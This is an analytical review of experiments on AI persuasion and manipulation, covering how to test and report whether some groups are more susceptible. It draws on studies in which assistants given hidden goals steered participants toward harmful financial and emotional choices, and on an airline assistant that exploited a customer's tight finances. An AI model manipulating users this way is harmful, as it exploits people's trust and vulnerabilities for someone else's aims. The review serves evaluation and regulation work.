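The petition study found the same pattern for attitudes, which conversations changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition. It found the opposite for behaviour, with conversations increasing signing mainly among people who had supported it. In a check, ceiling effects did not explain the reversal. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to the political distinction between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters.

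The behavioural result could still depend on the scale used to measure it. If persuasion multiplied everyone's odds of signing by 2.5, signing would rise from 5% to 12% among non-supporters and from 30% to 52% among supporters. So supporters' larger percentage-point gain doesn't show that they are psychologically easier to influence.

Neither result identifies a vulnerable kind of person. Someone who opposes a petition on asylum may support one on animal welfare, which would put them in a different group for each petition. The results do show that evaluators cannot assume the people whose beliefs change most are also those whose behaviour changes most.

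Similarly, instructing the model to supply information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the weakest of eight for getting signatures (16.2 points, against 23.7 for a combination of strategies). Across the eight strategies, the correlation between effects on attitudes and on signing was 0.18. With so few strategies, the approximate 95% interval runs from −0.60 to 0.79, so a strong relationship remains possible.

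### Traits that predict bad choices

Sabour and colleagues report that people with lower self-esteem made more harmful financial decisions, and suggest that they accept an AI's advice less critically. Their regression cannot support that explanation. It has roughly this form:

outcome = *β*₀ + *β*₁ assistant + *β*₂ trait + other terms

The coefficient *β*₂ compares people with different levels of the trait across all the assistants, including the neutral one. A test of susceptibility needs a further term, *β*₃ (assistant × trait). Suppose people with low self-esteem shift to a harmful option in 40% of cases with the neutral assistant and 70% with the manipulative one, while people with high self-esteem do so in 20% and 50%. Manipulation adds 30 percentage points in both groups, but a regression without *β*₃ would still link low self-esteem with harmful decisions.

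Chance could also explain most of the associations. The researchers fitted one model to the financial decisions and another to the emotional ones, which gave 52 coefficients for traits and other characteristics. Three had p-values below 0.05, close to the 2.6 expected if none of the characteristics mattered. No trait was significant in both models, and the coefficient for self-esteem changed sign between the two.

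Openness to experience is the most interesting candidate. Its coefficient was −0.08 in both models, with p = 0.07 each time, and different people took part in the two halves of the study. Combining the results gives p ≈ 0.01, but that is unremarkable for the strongest result among 26 coefficients, and a Bonferroni correction raises it to about 0.26. The same interaction is also missing here. The assistants could see each participant's personality scores, so they may have treated more open participants differently.

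The comparison between types of decision has the same omission. Participants shifted to a harmful option in 49.4% of financial cases and 32.2% of emotional ones, which Sabour and colleagues take as a sign that people are more easily swayed about money. But the rates already differed with the neutral assistant.

| Shifts to a harmful option | Neutral assistant | Hidden goal, no list of tactics | Effect |
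|---|---|---|---|
| Financial decisions | 28.3% | 61.4% | 33.1 points |
| Emotional decisions | 12.8% | 42.3% | 29.5 points |

The financial figures here match the results section and its supplementary table, though the abstract gives slightly different ones. If each decision is treated as independent, the 95% intervals are roughly 21 to 45 points for the financial effect and 19 to 40 for the emotional one. The difference between the two effects (the interaction) is 3.6 points, with an interval from about −13 to 20. Each participant made three decisions, so the true intervals are probably somewhat wider. The experiment gives good evidence that a hidden goal changes decisions, but almost no evidence about whether people are more susceptible to it in financial or emotional decisions.

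### A lead over human persuaders is not susceptibility

The debater study examined far more moderators than the other two Prolific projects. It divided participants by 14 demographic, political and psychological variables, which produced 49 subgroups. AI was significantly more persuasive than the human persuaders in 45 of them, with leads between 3.3 and 9.0 points. Only initial attitude and issue knowledge significantly changed the size of the lead after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The lead was 7.0 points for people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 for those who knew more.

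It would be easy to read this as evidence that most groups are equally susceptible to AI. But the lead is the effect of AI minus the effect of a human persuader, so it cancels out any difference in how easily a group is persuaded by both:

| Invented example | Effect of AI | Effect of human persuader | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 points | 4 points | 6 points |
| Group B | 20 points | 14 points | 6 points |

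Group B is twice as susceptible to AI as Group A, yet a test of AI's lead over human persuaders would find no difference between the groups. The lead can also differ between groups that are equally susceptible to AI. For example, people who know little about an issue might respond to AI as much as others do but be harder for human persuaders to move, which would increase AI's lead among them.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the study's average effects using a suitable control condition, in which participants chatted with a model about a non-political topic. They have published the data needed to reproduce their results, and the other two Prolific projects have also released replication materials. Researchers could therefore compare AI with the control condition in each group without running a new experiment, at least for traits included in the released files.

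### Why weak personalisation does not mean equal susceptibility

The attitude study also tested whether models persuade better when given information about the participant. In one version, the model received the participant's initial rating and written explanation. In others, the researchers either trained models on conversations with that information plus nine facts about the participant, including age, education, party and trust in AI, or used those facts to select the most promising reply. Overall, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point.

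This result is sometimes taken to mean that everyone is about equally persuadable. To see why that doesn't follow, it helps to split the effect of an argument on a group into parts:

effect = average + *s*(group) + *c*(argument) + *d*(group, argument)

Here *s* is how much more or less susceptible the group is than average, *c* is how much better or worse the argument is than average, and *d* is how well the argument suits that particular group. Choosing a different argument for each group can exploit only *d*. Susceptibility, averaged over the arguments, depends on *s*. Suppose a model can argue from cost or from fairness:

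| | Group A: cost | Group A: fairness | Group B: cost | Group B: fairness | Gain from tailoring | Gap in susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 14 | 0 points | 10 points |
| Case 2 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 points | 0 points |

The gain is how much the average effect increases when each group gets the argument that works better on it, instead of one chosen at random. In the first case, this tailoring adds nothing, even though group B is far more susceptible. In the second, it increases the average effect from 8 points to 12, although the groups are equally susceptible.

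The 0.43-point figure doesn't even show that *d* is small. Models without advance information could still adapt their arguments to what participants wrote during the conversation. The experiment measures what advance information added to that, and a better model might use the information more effectively.

Personalisation does matter for a different risk, which is targeting. Someone who knows which group is most susceptible can approach only that group, using the same message. In the first case above, contacting only group B raises the average effect from 9 points to 14 if the groups are the same size. The experiment assigned people to conversations at random, so it did not test targeting.

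### Differences between studies are not differences between people

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons of models with human persuaders from seven papers, covering 17,422 participants. The average difference was practically zero, at 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). However, results varied widely between studies (*I*² = 76%), and sampling error would explain only about a quarter of the variation in the estimates. The debater study has since found a clear lead for newer models.

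That figure doesn't measure how much individuals vary, because each study contributes only an average. If half the participants in every study move by 0 points and half by 20, every study averages 10 and *I*² is about zero, even though people differ widely. Conversely, *I*² will be high if everyone in one study moves by 5 points and everyone in another by 15, even though people within each study respond identically. As in the debater study, the combined outcome also compares AI with humans rather than with a control condition.

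The moderators in the meta-analysis were features of the studies: which model they used, whether it held a conversation or wrote a single message, and the topic. None was significant alone. Together they appeared to explain 82% of the variation between studies, but the regression estimated six coefficients from 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn of overfitting. GPT-3 models looked slightly less persuasive than GPT-4 models when the model was the only moderator tested (−0.06) but significantly more persuasive in the combined regression (+0.22), which is a sign that the estimates are unstable.

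Adding each study's average age to such a regression would not solve the problem, because studies with older participants might find larger effects for other reasons, such as longer conversations or a better model. Researchers need the individual records from each study to estimate how the persuasive effect varies with age within that study, before combining the estimates.

### Are persuasion effects much the same for everyone?

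The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in his book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that people from different political groups tend to change their views in the same direction, and by similar amounts, when they receive the same information. Opposing groups can therefore both change their views and still remain far apart. He bases this mainly on survey experiments about policy.

Some findings about AI fit this account. In the debater study, the average number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive each type of persuader was (*R*² = 0.89). If models persuade mainly by supplying information, and most people learn from information in similar ways, effects should be fairly similar across groups. The experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues found null results for five traits, including trust in AI and news habits, which are compatible with this, though the estimates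 are imprecise. But it also found that people were persuaded less when a model argued against their own party, which is not compatible with it.

Two findings weigh against extending the argument to manipulation. In the debater study, participants were poor at recognising false claims. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that the persuader had lied, so people who change their views in response to "information" may have been misled. In the petition study, supplying more information did not increase signing, so similar learning would not guarantee similar behaviour.

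The competing view is that some people are much more exposed to harm than others. This can be true even if familiar groups barely differ on average, because people within a group can vary far more than the group averages do. Moore and colleagues found two clusters of people whose averages differed by 40 points, which is consistent with such wide variation, although some of the difference may be noise.

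People can also be more exposed because they have more conversations. In the debater study, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points immediately afterwards to 1.9 points (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3) five to ten months later. Someone who talks to a persuasive chatbot every day could be influenced more in total than a more susceptible person who uses it once, but none of these experiments measured that.

Larger samples make it easier to separate the two views. The next table shows roughly how large a difference in treatment effect would have to be for each project to detect it with 80% power. For the attitude and debater studies, the calculations use the spread of ratings implied by the published intervals. They assume 5,000 controls and 70,000 persuaded participants in the attitude study, and signing rates near 50% in the petition study. All the calculations assume independent observations.

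| Study | Average effect | Two equal groups | Smaller group is 10% of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude study | 9.4 points | 1.3 points | 2.2 points |
| Debater study | 13.9 points | 3 points | 5 points |
| Petition study, second experiment | 19.7 points | 7 points | 12 points |
| Sabour and colleagues | 30 points | 20 points | 33 points |

The attitude study is large enough to detect modest differences between broad groups, so a null result would be strong evidence that effects on political attitudes are similar across those groups. Sabour and colleagues' experiment could detect only a very large difference. The evidence about manipulation is therefore much weaker than the evidence about political argument, and neither study has yet ruled out a small group of highly susceptible people.

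### Who was left out

All four projects excluded anyone under 18. Sabour and colleagues also excluded people with current physical or mental illness, and required experience with AI assistants. Their participants dealt with invented problems, such as a hypothetical user's poor self-image, rather than their own. These were reasonable precautions for an experiment that encouraged harmful choices, but we can't infer from the result how a depressed person would respond to the same assistant during a real crisis.

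A large sample can still underrepresent some groups. Suppose 1% of adults are in a severe crisis, and they are a tenth as likely as others to join an online study. A sample of 76,977 would contain about 77 of them, and a control arm of 5,000 would contain about five. The researchers could not identify them without asking about the crisis. If these people moved by 40 points and everyone else by 10, the average effect would be only 0.03 points higher than if everyone had moved by 10.

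Selection can also hide differences between groups that are well represented. People who join Prolific can use a computer and are willing to spend time on online tasks, which probably makes its older members less typical of their age group than its younger ones. In an invented example, people who are confident with technology move by 8 points and people who are not move by 16:

| | Confident share of public | Average effect in public | Confident share of panel | Average effect in panel |
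|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | 50% | 12.0 points | 95% | 8.4 points |
| Younger people | 90% | 8.8 points | 98% | 8.2 points |

The sample shows a gap of 0.2 points instead of the true 3.2. Recruiting more older people from the same panel, or weighting the sample to match the national age distribution, would not recover the true gap, because the older people who didn't join differ from those who did. Also weighting by confidence would help in this example, but only if the researchers had measured confidence and recruited enough people who lacked it.

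Selection could instead lead panel studies to overstate how easily the public changes its mind, because people who agree to a long political conversation may be unusually open to new arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would not choose to take part may respond differently. The meta-analysis doesn't show whether they do, because all of its studies also recruited from online panels.

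### Which group differences have been replicated?

The best-supported difference is that AI conversations changed attitudes more among people who did not already agree, which was true in both the attitude study and the petition study. The debater study indirectly supports this through AI's lead over humans. All three studies come from overlapping teams and used British political topics, so an independent replication elsewhere would still be valuable. The opposite pattern for signing petitions comes from one project and also needs replication.

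No difference by age, sex, education or mental health has been replicated in these experiments. The results for issue knowledge, openness and political party each come from a single project, and only the party result is about the effect of AI compared with no conversation. Akbulut and colleagues report differences between Britain, the United States and India, but the other projects were not designed to compare countries. Sabour and colleagues recruited both Chinese and English speakers, but their regression included language only as another trait, with no interaction term.

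## What should a report of subgroup results contain?

The experiments with people seldom reported the figure needed to support a claim that groups differ in susceptibility, even when the researchers had collected the data to calculate it. Medical trials have long had the same problem, and medicine now has the most detailed rules for reporting subgroup results.

### Rules from medicine

Before the *New England Journal of Medicine* issued guidance on reporting subgroup analyses, Wang, Lagakos and colleagues (2007, *Statistics in Medicine — Reporting of Subgroup Analyses in Clinical Trials*) examined 97 trials it had published in a single year. Of these, 59 reported subgroup analyses, but only 16 of the 59 reported an interaction test for every one. In 40 of the 59, readers couldn't tell whether the researchers had planned any of the analyses in advance. Researchers claimed in 15 that the treatment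 worked differently in different groups, but they warned about the number of tests in only two of those.

The guidance follows the sections of an article:

- **Abstract:** Mention a subgroup result only if it concerns the trial's primary outcome, the researchers planned it in advance, and they interpreted it alongside all the other planned subgroup analyses.
- **Methods:** State how many planned and unplanned analyses the researchers ran, and how many they report. Give the outcome and the test for each, and explain how the number of tests affects the risk of false positives.
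- **Results:** Report interaction tests where possible, with the effect and its confidence interval in every group. A forest plot, which shows each group's effect and interval on its own line, does this well.
- **Discussion:** Avoid overinterpreting differences, and cite evidence from other studies on both sides.

A report does not have to include a formal correction for multiple tests. Wang and colleagues approve of a trial of calcium and vitamin D in 36,282 women that planned 60 subgroup analyses, covering four fracture outcomes and 15 characteristics. The researchers simply told readers to expect up to three significant interactions by chance.

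*Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)* (Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues, 2020) gives readers a way to grade a claim of "effect modification", the medical term for a treatment effect that varies with a trait, once the claim has appeared. The reader first picks one outcome, one trait and one measure of the effect, because the grade can depend on the measure. In one diabetes trial, for example, a lifestyle programme reduced the risk by a similar proportion in everyone, but by far more percentage points in high-risk patients. The reader then answers five questions, each with four possible answers, and the table shows the two extreme answers to each question.

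| Question | Most credible | Least credible |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers predict the direction? | Yes, in an earlier protocol | No, or the result went the other way |
| Does earlier evidence agree? | A related trial found a significant difference in the same direction | Earlier evidence pointed the other way |
| Could chance explain it? | Interaction p-value of 0.005 or less | Interaction p-value above 0.05 |
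| How many traits did they test? | Three or fewer, or they allowed for the number | More than about ten, with no allowance |
| How did they divide a continuous trait such as age? | They used the full range | They searched for the cut-off with the largest difference |

The overall grade is very low, low, moderate or high, roughly corresponding to less than 25%, 25–50%, 50–75% and more than 75% confidence that the difference is real. One answer from the last column usually limits the grade to moderate, and two limit it to low. For a low or very low grade, Schandelmaier and colleagues advise using the trial's overall effect for every group.

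This standard is demanding. Aldahoul and colleagues found that people moved less when a model argued against their own party. That finding does well on the questions about chance and the number of traits, but it contradicted both the researchers' prediction and their pilot study. Those two answers belong in the last column, so the grade can't be higher than low.

ICEMAN also requires researchers to have measured the trait before or at random assignment, unless the treatment can't change it. In a trial of intensive insulin, the treatment appeared to increase deaths among patients who spent less than three days in intensive care and reduce them among those who stayed longer. But the treatment shortened stays, so within each group, the two arms contained different kinds of patients. An evaluator who groups people by how long they talked to a model, or how much they trusted it afterwards, makes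 the same mistake.

CONSORT is a checklist for reporting randomised trials in general. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, set out its latest version, which has 30 items. Those most relevant to group comparisons are:

- where readers can find the protocol and analysis plan (item 3)
- where they can get anonymised individual data and the statistical code (item 4)
- which outcomes or analyses the researchers added later, and why (item 10)
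- whom each analysis includes and how it handles missing data (items 21b and 21c)
- how many people in each arm the researchers analysed for each outcome (item 26)

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* adds that researchers should describe a placebo in as much detail as the treatment. In a manipulation experiment, this means publishing the control leaflet as well as the model's instructions. Researchers should also state the outcome rates they expected in each arm when they calculated the sample size.

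Checklists seem to make reports more complete. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of evaluations covering 16,604 trials, in which journals that endorsed the CONSORT checklist had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 items. They note that this doesn't prove the endorsement caused the difference.

### Current practice in AI

AI researchers have mostly advice, rather than settled rules, on how to report subgroup results. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) describe the choices involved in a disaggregated evaluation, which reports a system's performance separately for different groups. They ask evaluators to document those choices, starting with whether the evaluation is confirmatory or exploratory. A confirmatory evaluation tests a hypothesis stated in advance and has to account for everything else that affects performance. They consider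 most well-known disaggregated evaluations exploratory.

Evaluators can handle factors other than group membership by using data that reflect real conditions, holding those factors constant, or testing a range of values for each. Holding them constant can hide a difference between groups. For example, face-detection systems lose more accuracy in poor light for people with darker skin, so a test in good light would miss the problem. Similarly, a manipulation test in which every persona is calm and well informed could miss a difference that appears only when users are distressed.

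Barocas and colleagues use face recognition as their main example. Evaluators can compare its error rates between groups without a control condition. Tests of susceptibility also need each group's control rate, because the final rate means little without it.

Recent advice on AI statistics is more basic. Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. The Canadian AI Safety Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have proposed guidelines that call for confidence intervals and steps to reduce judge errors. Arawjo points out that such guidelines often don't specify which methods to use, particularly for small samples.

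Dementaviciute and colleagues make four recommendations specifically for persuasion tests:

- Use several tasks that match the risk, and state what the model was asked to do in each.
- Report refusals, including indirect ones, separately from persuasive success.
- Report how closely the scores follow the models' general capability.
- Where possible, use more than one judge or simulated user, and check the results against human judgements.

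None of these concerns user groups, but one of their results shows why a pooled score isn't enough. In a test of persuading simulated users to eat less meat, 15 models were ranked separately on an easily persuaded persona and a resistant one. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.30. With so few models, the standard error is about 0.27, so this isn't evidence that the order truly reverses, but it does mean a model's pooled rank is a poor guide to how it would do with either persona.

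Developers' own publications can contain even less detail. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) summarises the nine Google DeepMind studies that Akbulut and colleagues reported. King reports that the AI was least effective on health topics, but gives no results by user group and no confidence intervals. This is a short post for a general audience, and the full research paper does compare countries. The company has also released the materials needed to repeat the studies, and it bases its manipulation tests of models such as Gemini 3 Pro on the same evaluations.

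OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1, a safety document published with the model, includes the MakeMePay and MakeMeSay tests. Language models play both parties in these tests, so there are no user groups to report. OpenAI could vary the target's persona, but the results would still describe simulated users.

### Vulnerable groups in European law

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, gives developers a legal reason to examine results by group. It prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's or group's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system's objective or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

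Different parts of this definition need different measurements. Evidence that a model uses a disclosed vulnerability against the user helps to assess exploitation. For example, the airline assistant in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues used a customer's tight finances to promote the voucher. The treatment effect within a group helps to assess whether the system distorted behaviour. Harm has to be measured by the outcome itself, such as how much money people lost.

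The interaction matters less than one might expect. If a model shifts everyone's choices by 10 points, it has distorted older people's behaviour even though they are no more susceptible than anyone else. The equal effects make it harder to argue that the model exploited their age, but Article 5(1)(a) may still apply because it covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whoever the target is.

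Finding no average difference doesn't rule out a breach either, because the ban also protects individuals. A model that exploited one user in fifty could barely change the group's average. The ban's list of vulnerabilities is also narrower than the range of traits researchers usually test. Sex and personality are not on it, and education or loneliness would count only as part of a person's social or economic situation.

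Dementaviciute and colleagues note that companies with the most advanced models, if they sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, promise to assess a set of systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. They warn that the choice of test may largely determine how those models rank. Among the five most advanced models they studied, the average correlation between tests was 0.00. They advise regulators to ask which tasks a developer used, what it told the model to do and how it scored refusals. A regulator concerned about vulnerable users should also ask for the results for each group.

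### A checklist for manipulation tests

Suppose the researchers repeat the invented phone-contract experiment with 8,000 people, half of them aged 65 or over. In each age group, they randomly assign 2,000 people to the model and 2,000 to the leaflet. Some participants leave before choosing a contract.

| User group and arm | Assigned | Made a choice | Chose the expensive contract |
|---|---|---|---|
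| Under 65, leaflet | 2,000 | 1,960 | 588 (30%) |
| Under 65, model | 2,000 | 1,900 | 760 (40%) |
| 65 and over, leaflet | 2,000 | 1,940 | 543 (28%) |
| 65 and over, model | 2,000 | 1,800 | 774 (43%) |

The next table lists what their report should contain, the reason for each item, and what they would write.

| Item | Reason | Entry for this study |
|---|---|---|
| Groups and predicted direction | A prediction made after seeing the data is not a test | Registered before recruitment: a larger effect at 65 and over |
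| Number of comparisons | More tests produce more chance findings | One planned (age) and five exploratory (education, income, region, living alone, trust in AI) |
| People per group and arm | The smallest cells limit precision | 1,800 to 1,960 per cell; planned for 80% power to detect a 6-point interaction |
| Control rates | Different starting points can change the result on another scale | 30% under 65, 28% at 65 and over |
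| Interaction in percentage points | It directly measures the difference in susceptibility | 5.0 points (95% interval 0.7 to 9.3) |
| Prompts and persona texts | Wording can produce a difference by itself | No personas; model not told anyone's age; instructions and leaflet in the appendix |
| Judge accuracy by group | Unequal errors can create or hide a gap | Sensitivity 85% and specificity 96% under 65; 84% and 91% at 65 and over |
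| Refusals | They can hide what a model does when it tries | 3% of conversations under 65, 6% at 65 and over; all kept in the analysis |
| Missing data | The people who leave may differ between groups | 5% under 65 and 10% at 65 and over left the model arm; 2% and 3% left the leaflet arm |

Each entry helps readers interpret the main result. The older group starts lower and ends higher, so its effect is larger whether measured in percentage points, ratios or odds. The interval for the difference excludes zero, but if 5 points is the smallest difference worth acting on, the interval doesn't show whether the true difference is that large.

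The missing data matter more. If the researchers count everyone who left as declining the contract, the treatment effects fall to 8.6 points in the younger group and 11.6 in the older one, and the interaction is 3.0 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 7.1. The evidence that older people are more susceptible therefore depends on what the people who left would have chosen.

Correcting for the judge's errors changes a separate finding about the model's behaviour. The judge scored one randomly chosen reply from each conversation, to keep the observations independent. It flagged manipulative tactics in 18% of the replies to younger people and 24% of those to older people. People had labelled 200 clean and 100 manipulative replies to each group so that the judge's error rates could be estimated. After correction, the rates are 17.3% and 20.0%, and the gap falls from 6 percentage points to 2.7,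 with an interval from about −4 to 9.

An accurate summary would read: "The model increased purchases of the expensive contract by 10 points among people under 65 and by 15 points among people aged 65 and over. The planned comparison gave a difference of 5 points (95% interval 0.7 to 9.3), but the difference could be as small as zero if the people who dropped out would have declined the contract. We found no clear difference in how often the model used manipulative tactics." Wang and colleagues' rules would allow this result in the abstract because the researchers planned the comparison and it concerns the primary outcome.

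If a study uses simulated users, the report should give the number of personas in each group as well as the number of conversations. It should also name the model that simulated the users and include the full text of every persona.

Completing the checklist doesn't guarantee that the entries are true. Schandelmaier and colleagues prefer a dated protocol, warning that authors' statements about which analyses they planned are not always reliable. Wang and colleagues add that planning dozens of comparisons in advance doesn't prevent false positives.

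### Privacy, small cells and stigma

Detailed counts can reveal what individuals did. Suppose a company tests a model on its own customers and reports that all three participants over 80 in one region bought the contract. Anyone who knows that a neighbour in that group took part can tell that she bought it. Merging cells of fewer than ten people in the published tables reduces this risk, as long as readers can't recover the original counts by subtracting other cells from the total. The research team can still calculate the interaction from the full data and give approved researchers access to the unmerged counts.

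Restricting access to a dataset can also prevent others from repeating a test exactly. Barocas and colleagues describe a well-known study of gender classifiers whose face dataset was made available only for non-commercial research, to prevent misuse. Companies that wanted to check their own products had to build a substitute, which could never be identical.

The groups named in Article 5(1)(b) are also among the hardest to study. Information about a disability is health data, which EU law protects more strictly than age or income. Researchers could infer a disability from someone's messages instead of asking, but Barocas and colleagues warn that inferred labels can be wrong and raise ethical questions about imposing an identity on people. Recruiting more people from a disadvantaged group improves precision, but it adds to the burden on that group.

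Stigma is harder to prevent, because readers quickly take a finding about a group's average as a description of everyone in it. In the invented study, 57% of the older people who talked to the model still declined the contract, so a headline calling older people gullible would misdescribe them. "This model's sales pitch had a larger effect on people aged 65 and over" is more accurate, and it puts the responsibility on the product. Researchers can also show how much individual reactions overlap between the groups.

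If a difference between groups is real, publishing it also helps fraudsters choose whom to target. It can therefore be sensible to share the most effective manipulative prompts only with other evaluators, even though this makes the study harder to check. Withholding the group results would be worse, because the people at risk and those who could protect them would not learn about the difference.

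Some people may not want researchers to compare their group with others, and Barocas and colleagues ask who should decide whether to make such comparisons. Researchers can at least consult members of the group before choosing the traits, the outcome and the wording of the results. CONSORT 2025 has a new item (item 8) for reporting this kind of involvement, and manipulation studies could adopt it unchanged.
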